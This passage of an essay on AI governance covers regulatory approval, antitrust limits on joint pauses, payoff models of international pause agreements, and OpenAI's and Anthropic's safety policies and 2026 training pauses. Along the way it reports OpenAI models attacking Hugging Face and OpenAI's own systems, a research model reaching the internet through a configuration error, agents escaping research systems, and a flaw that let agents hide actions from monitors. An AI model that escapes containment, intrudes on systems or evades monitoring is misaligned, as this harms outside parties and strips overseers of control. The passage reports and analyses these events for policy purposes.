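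Regulators would need to approve AI systems at an earlier stage than they approve drugs. An untested drug in a laboratory endangers few people, but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any release. Approval would therefore have to cover training and internal use as well as sales. Regulators would also need a test they could trust. A clinical trial measures what a drug does to patients, but nobody has an equally direct way to measure whether a more capable AI system would escape control.

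The AI Futures Project has proposed a similar scheme, in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government caps that risk. The group thinks this would lower the probability of catastrophe in its scenario from 75 to about 40 percent. That estimate is a judgement, and Gan uses it as an input, so his model doesn't provide separate evidence for it.

### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

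AI companies could try to set a common limit themselves, but American competition law might stop them. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually rule an agreement between competitors to limit output illegal without considering the reasons for it. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into this category.

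Felstead compares versions of a plan in which labs pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If each lab decides for itself under public pressure, the legal risk is low, but there is little reason to expect rivals to follow. A formal agreement carries the greatest legal risk. Separate contracts between each lab and the same auditor are easier to defend. But the commitments, checks and penalties for cheating that make a pause work are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

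A safety argument may not protect the labs from antitrust liability. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to an argument about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and triple damages. Seeking advance approval from the authorities often takes months, according to Just Security.

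The courts have some reason to be suspicious of agreements to slow down. In the earlier contest for a $36 billion prize, three firms that halved their effort together would each save $4 billion. Such an agreement can therefore be both good for safety and profitable for the companies, and an outsider may struggle to tell which of these motivated them.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Schiff and Banks, is meant to separate the two. It would exempt agreements to delay or limit AI development if their exclusive purpose is to reduce certain serious risks. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department first, and in court they would have to prove their purpose. The attorney general could still seek to block an agreement that seemed likely to increase those risks overall. Because of the $4 billion saving, even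 companies that sincerely want to be safe might find it hard to prove that safety was their "exclusive purpose".

The bill would let companies make an agreement without requiring any of them to join. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified capability levels, since companies that obey a legal duty aren't conspiring. Such a law would therefore largely avoid the competition problem, and it would also bind companies that would never have signed an agreement.

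### Rivals abroad

A national law binds only the firms in its jurisdiction, and some American politicians fear that slowing down would hand the lead to China. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* collects their objections. Vice President JD Vance warned that after a pause Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. The article rejects the idea that America is in a race it must win at all costs.

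Companies could also move abroad. A government can reduce the benefit of moving by applying its rules to every AI system sold in its market, just as a foreign drug maker needs approval to sell in the United States. Such rules would not cover a company or government that developed a powerful system abroad and kept it for its own use.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper that models a leading country and a follower six months behind, gives the objection some support. In the model, some domestic rules, such as a monthly cap on risk, make the leader safer but raise the risk for the world. These rules slow the leader mostly late in the race, which lets the follower catch up when AI is already very capable.

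The same paper also offers a reply, which is that slowing the leader slows followers too if they depend heavily on it. In the paper's main scenario, about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from learning what the leader has already discovered. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn and must rely on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. Gan calculates the 81 percent from an assumed lead and catch-up time rather than measuring it.

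A leader that paused alone for up to a year would keep its lead and lower the probability of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, almost as much as if both countries paused (27 percent). These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country gets through the dangerous period of development. If the follower's own development remains dangerous afterwards, the probability with a two-year pause by both countries is 79 percent instead of 7 percent.

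A much stricter national rule would fail against a foreign rival that keeps racing. The leader must put about 0.86 percent of its computing power into capability research to stay ahead indefinitely. The best common rule for domestic labs allows only 0.06 percent, so the 69-month schedule is realistic only if foreign competitors also slow down.

### An agreement between countries

Gan also asks when two countries would keep an agreement to pause. In his example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and restarts. If q is the chance of being found out, cheating doesn't pay when

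3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q ≤ 2.5,

which requires q to be at least 32 percent. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without being certain to catch it, although a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

The pause becomes harder to maintain as computing power grows. A follower that began cheating at the start would need 12 months to catch the paused leader, but one that began two years later would need less than six. Inspectors then have less time to find the violation, so they must look harder. In the example, monitoring initially costs each country 0.86, which is less than the 1.5 it gains from mutual restraint. After 18.9 months the cost reaches 1.5, and the agreement is no longer worth keeping. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement last 31.8 months, while doubling it would make the agreement impossible from the start.

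These dates are only illustrations because the payoffs are assumptions, but they suggest that a long pause needs cheaper monitoring or other improvements over time. The AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China includes a five-year pause.

Better monitoring can also be dangerous near the end of a race. Tan argues that a country can wait if it knows its rival is far from AGI, but may rush out an unsafe system first if it sees that the rival is about to succeed. He therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize, so that the country in second place has something to gain by waiting.

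## What AI developers have done under rules and rivalry

AI companies are in much the same position as the two countries in Gan's example, because a company that holds back can't be sure its rivals will do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic have written safety policies that depend partly on what their rivals do.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the safeguards the company requires for models that could help people build biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. A model can reach a High or a Critical level of danger in each area. If a rival releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only after rigorously confirming what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall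 risk, publicly announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause as summarised in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which says the company "may adjust our requirements." An invented example shows why the clause might worry people. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale, and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards of 4. OpenAI could then drop to 5 and still be the safer company. If the rival later dropped to 2, OpenAI could drop to 3. The condition about overall risk might stop this decline, but it becomes easier to meet once a dangerous model is on the market, because OpenAI's model then adds less to the total risk.

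Anthropic once promised to pause training if its safety procedures fell behind its models' capabilities (PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording). It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The new policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

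An appendix explains when Anthropic will still delay. It concerns "highly capable" models, which could produce in one year what took two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no rival is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
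| Every rival with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed those measures, and delay until it can |
| A rival has a better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt as cheaply | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and some rivals are careless | No commitment to delay |

The pressure to race is greatest in the case shown in the last row. Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors in version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July.

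In the second row, Anthropic promises to be careful if all its rivals are. That promise would make the race a coordination game instead of a prisoner's dilemma, but nobody can tell yet whether Anthropic would keep it.

The change may have explanations other than rivalry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* suggests that the old policy rewarded Anthropic for not admitting that a model was dangerous, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A less charitable explanation is that Anthropic found a costly promise inconvenient and used rivalry as a respectable reason to drop it. The change may also be smaller than it looks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a member of Anthropic's staff who pushed for the new version points out that the company could always revise its commitments, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar ones.

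OpenAI's clause appeared shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Competition could explain the shorter reviews, but so could better automated tests. The framework says OpenAI needs automated tests because it now releases models more often.

The two policies are good evidence that companies treat a rival's carelessness as a reason to relax their own standards, because the companies admit it in documents meant to reassure the public. The policies don't show how far the standards would fall.

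### Pauses that no court ordered

In the second half of 2026, both companies slowed some of their work without a legal order.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 | To secure its research systems and expand monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18, with no end date given | To gather more evidence that its models behave as intended |
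| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, ending October 1 | A research model had reached the internet |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date given | To meet its safety standards |
| Anthropic | First stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve security and alignment |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. The model can often run code and use other software during this training, which gives it chances to break into systems it shouldn't access.

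The first two pauses followed OpenAI's discovery that its models had attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each type of work separately before restarting it. OpenAI wrote that the stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest run was on hold.

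OpenAI also had its own rule, set out in the 2025 framework, that it must halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It confirmed this on September 1 in *Path to Astra*, which also described stronger safeguards for the model's release. The company began releasing Astra that week. The rule didn't hold Astra back for long because OpenAI decides which safeguards are enough. OpenAI had also said in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on August 18 it was still promising that update.

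The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents did so through previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1. Separately, METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

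### Why did they stop?

The need for security explains much of what OpenAI did. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models broke into parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Even a company that cared only about profit would want to repair its research systems, because they hold its most valuable secrets. The length of the September pause also fits this explanation, since OpenAI restarted as soon as it had fixed the flaws.

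Expected liability may also have contributed to the pauses. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue or take their business elsewhere. California's subpoena and lawsuit came after both pauses had begun, so they can't have caused the pauses, but OpenAI's lawyers could have anticipated similar legal action. The fines in the new state laws are too small to explain weeks of lost training.

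Reputation is harder to separate from the other motives. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents the pauses and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as proof of the company's caution, and says its new requirements slow its releases. But a model OpenAI doesn't trust could also harm paying customers, so commercial interest alone may explain the decision to hold it back.

Anthropic's delay is the better test of whether a company will slow down for safety alone, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident prompted it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the six-week delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's main scenario, a one-month delay reduces a lab's expected payoff by 2.75 percent, so a six-week delay would reduce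 it by nearly 4 percent if the lab never made up the lost time.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on November 30, the day Amodei announced it. If investors reward caution, a company may lose less by slowing down than the contest model implies. But one day's price change is weak evidence, especially for a company that had first sold shares to the public on November 19. Amodei also published a long essay that day, and investors may have been reacting to that or to something else.

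The delay is also small relative to Anthropic's pace. METR, which examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the company would still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it would have at its earlier pace.

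Both companies paused while their rivals were free to continue, which is evidence against the idea that competition makes it impossible for a company to slow down alone. But OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days, and it released a more dangerous model between them. The best common rule in Gan's model would lengthen the period of dangerous development by 51 months. The reasons that persuade a company to pause for a few weeks may never persuade it to accept a delay of several years.

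In August, OpenAI's chief scientist told reporters that he felt great urgency, partly because OpenAI had to prepare for others to develop similar AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### The cost of being careful alone

OpenAI's new monitoring system gives a rough idea of how much one safety measure can add to a developer's computing costs. The system checks what models do as they work and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the models it monitors.

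Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100, as in the basic contest, and monitoring raises the cost of each unit of effort from 1 to 1.2.

| Who pays for monitoring | A's effort | B's effort | A's chance of winning | A's profit | B's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither firm | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Only A | 20.7 | 24.8 | 45% | 20.7 | 29.8 |
| Both firms | 20.8 | 20.8 | 50% | 25 | 25 |

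If A monitors alone, it loses about a sixth of its profit and B gains. If both must monitor, each earns as much as before, as with any price rise that affects both equally. A firm that wants to monitor its models therefore has a selfish reason to want a law that makes its rivals do the same. The example exaggerates the cost to OpenAI, because the 20 percent applies only to the computing power it monitors, not to everything it spends on the race.

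OpenAI made this argument itself on November 30, in *People must remain in control of the future*. It wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed similar standards. It proposed requiring developers to show they have enough safeguards before going past certain levels of capability, measured partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. OpenAI also published its own progress on that measure, although rivals could learn from it. If other companies did the same, a shared pace could be easier to sustain, as it is in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

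OpenAI has also asked for "government interventions that shift incentives" as part of a plan to pace AI development, so at least one company in the race thinks governments can change its incentives. It wants governments to do this alongside collective action by the labs, and to make it easier for the labs to monitor one another. In September, it said international standards could help solve collective action problems between countries (Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*).

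### A fair rule or a protected market?

In his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and international cooperation. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Amodei published it after the AI workers asked in July for tools to slow development, and before the White House Accord.

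Amodei (2026) proposes principles for a law in the November 30 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. They would have to let the government or licensed testers examine their models, and the authorities could block a release that was too dangerous. Companies would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei still rejects a complete halt, which he thinks is impossible and would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

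Anthropic has already begun its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days, between a sixth and a quarter of the length it says it would accept if everyone had to wait. The Responsible Scaling Policy has a similar gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry. One would expect such gaps from a company that wants to slow down but fears falling behind competitors, and also from one that likes to recommend strict rules it doesn't think will pass.

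Critics of the September essay suspected another motive, to restrict competition through tighter rules and give established companies more influence over the industry's standards. The suspicion is reasonable, since in the earlier three-firm example, a fixed cost that drove one firm out raised the profit of the other two from 11.1 to 13. Mandatory tests and resident evaluators could have that effect if they cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one.

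The waiting period would apply to every company when it reached the same level of capability. A company three months behind the leader would still be three months behind afterwards, unless it had used the leader's wait to learn from the leader's work. The rule would let the leader slow down without losing its lead, and it wouldn't drive out the follower. Leading companies could like such a rule for selfish reasons even if it also made everyone safer.

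Some evidence counts against protection from smaller firms as the main motive. Anthropic says in its policy that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and OpenAI says it wants an industry in which many companies can succeed. Companies give up nothing by making such statements, so the delays are better evidence. A company that wanted only protection would have little reason to hold back its own models first, except perhaps to make its lobbying more convincing. The companies probably have both motives. Legislators don't need to settle which is stronger if they exempt small developers from the fixed costs and apply the limits on speed to every company near the frontier.

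### Opposing rules and avoiding them

Companies have also fought rules that would have cost them more. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed a California bill, SB 1047, and told the senator behind it that it would slow innovation. For some first violations, the bill would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum fine would have been $100 million, or 33 times the highest fine in the Illinois law that OpenAI supported two years later. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

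This record fits the simple theory that a company accepts a rule as long as the rule is too weak to affect its plans. But the capability limits OpenAI proposed in November 2026 would be much stricter than anything in SB 1047. OpenAI's models had become far more dangerous in the meantime, and it may have changed its mind. It also wanted national rules instead of state ones, and could oppose a state bill for that reason alone.

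In March 2025, OpenAI proposed exempting developers who worked voluntarily with the federal government from state AI laws. Congress then considered a moratorium on state AI regulation, which Amodei publicly opposed, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill. A single national law would save companies from complying with many different state laws, but it could also impose weaker duties on them. Companies that support national rules therefore don't necessarily want strict ones.

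A company can also avoid a rule by not offering its product where the rule applies. Meta said in July 2024 that it would keep its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. Apple delayed its AI features for iPhone users in the EU until April 2025 because of a European competition law. Neither company blamed the AI Act, and both may have hoped to pressure regulators.

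These decisions show that rules can change where and when a company releases a product, but not that rules slow development. A company that keeps a model out of Europe loses European sales, but it still wants to finish the model as soon as possible for other markets. It could even hurry more if it is counting on an early start in those markets to make up for the lost sales.

### What a before-and-after comparison would need

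To measure how much a law changes the race, researchers would need to compare release dates, testing time or safety spending before and after it took effect. They would also need a similar group of developers that the law didn't cover. The American state laws are too new to have produced much data, and nearly every leading American developer sells in California, so there is no obvious comparison group. The attack on Hugging Face also changed how companies behaved in the same year, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the laws.

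METR estimates that Anthropic's development roughly doubled in speed over a year in which California's law came into force, so the law didn't stop Anthropic from accelerating. METR's researchers think much of the increase came from AI helping to build its successors. Anthropic might have moved even faster without the law, but compliance costs are so small that a large difference seems unlikely.
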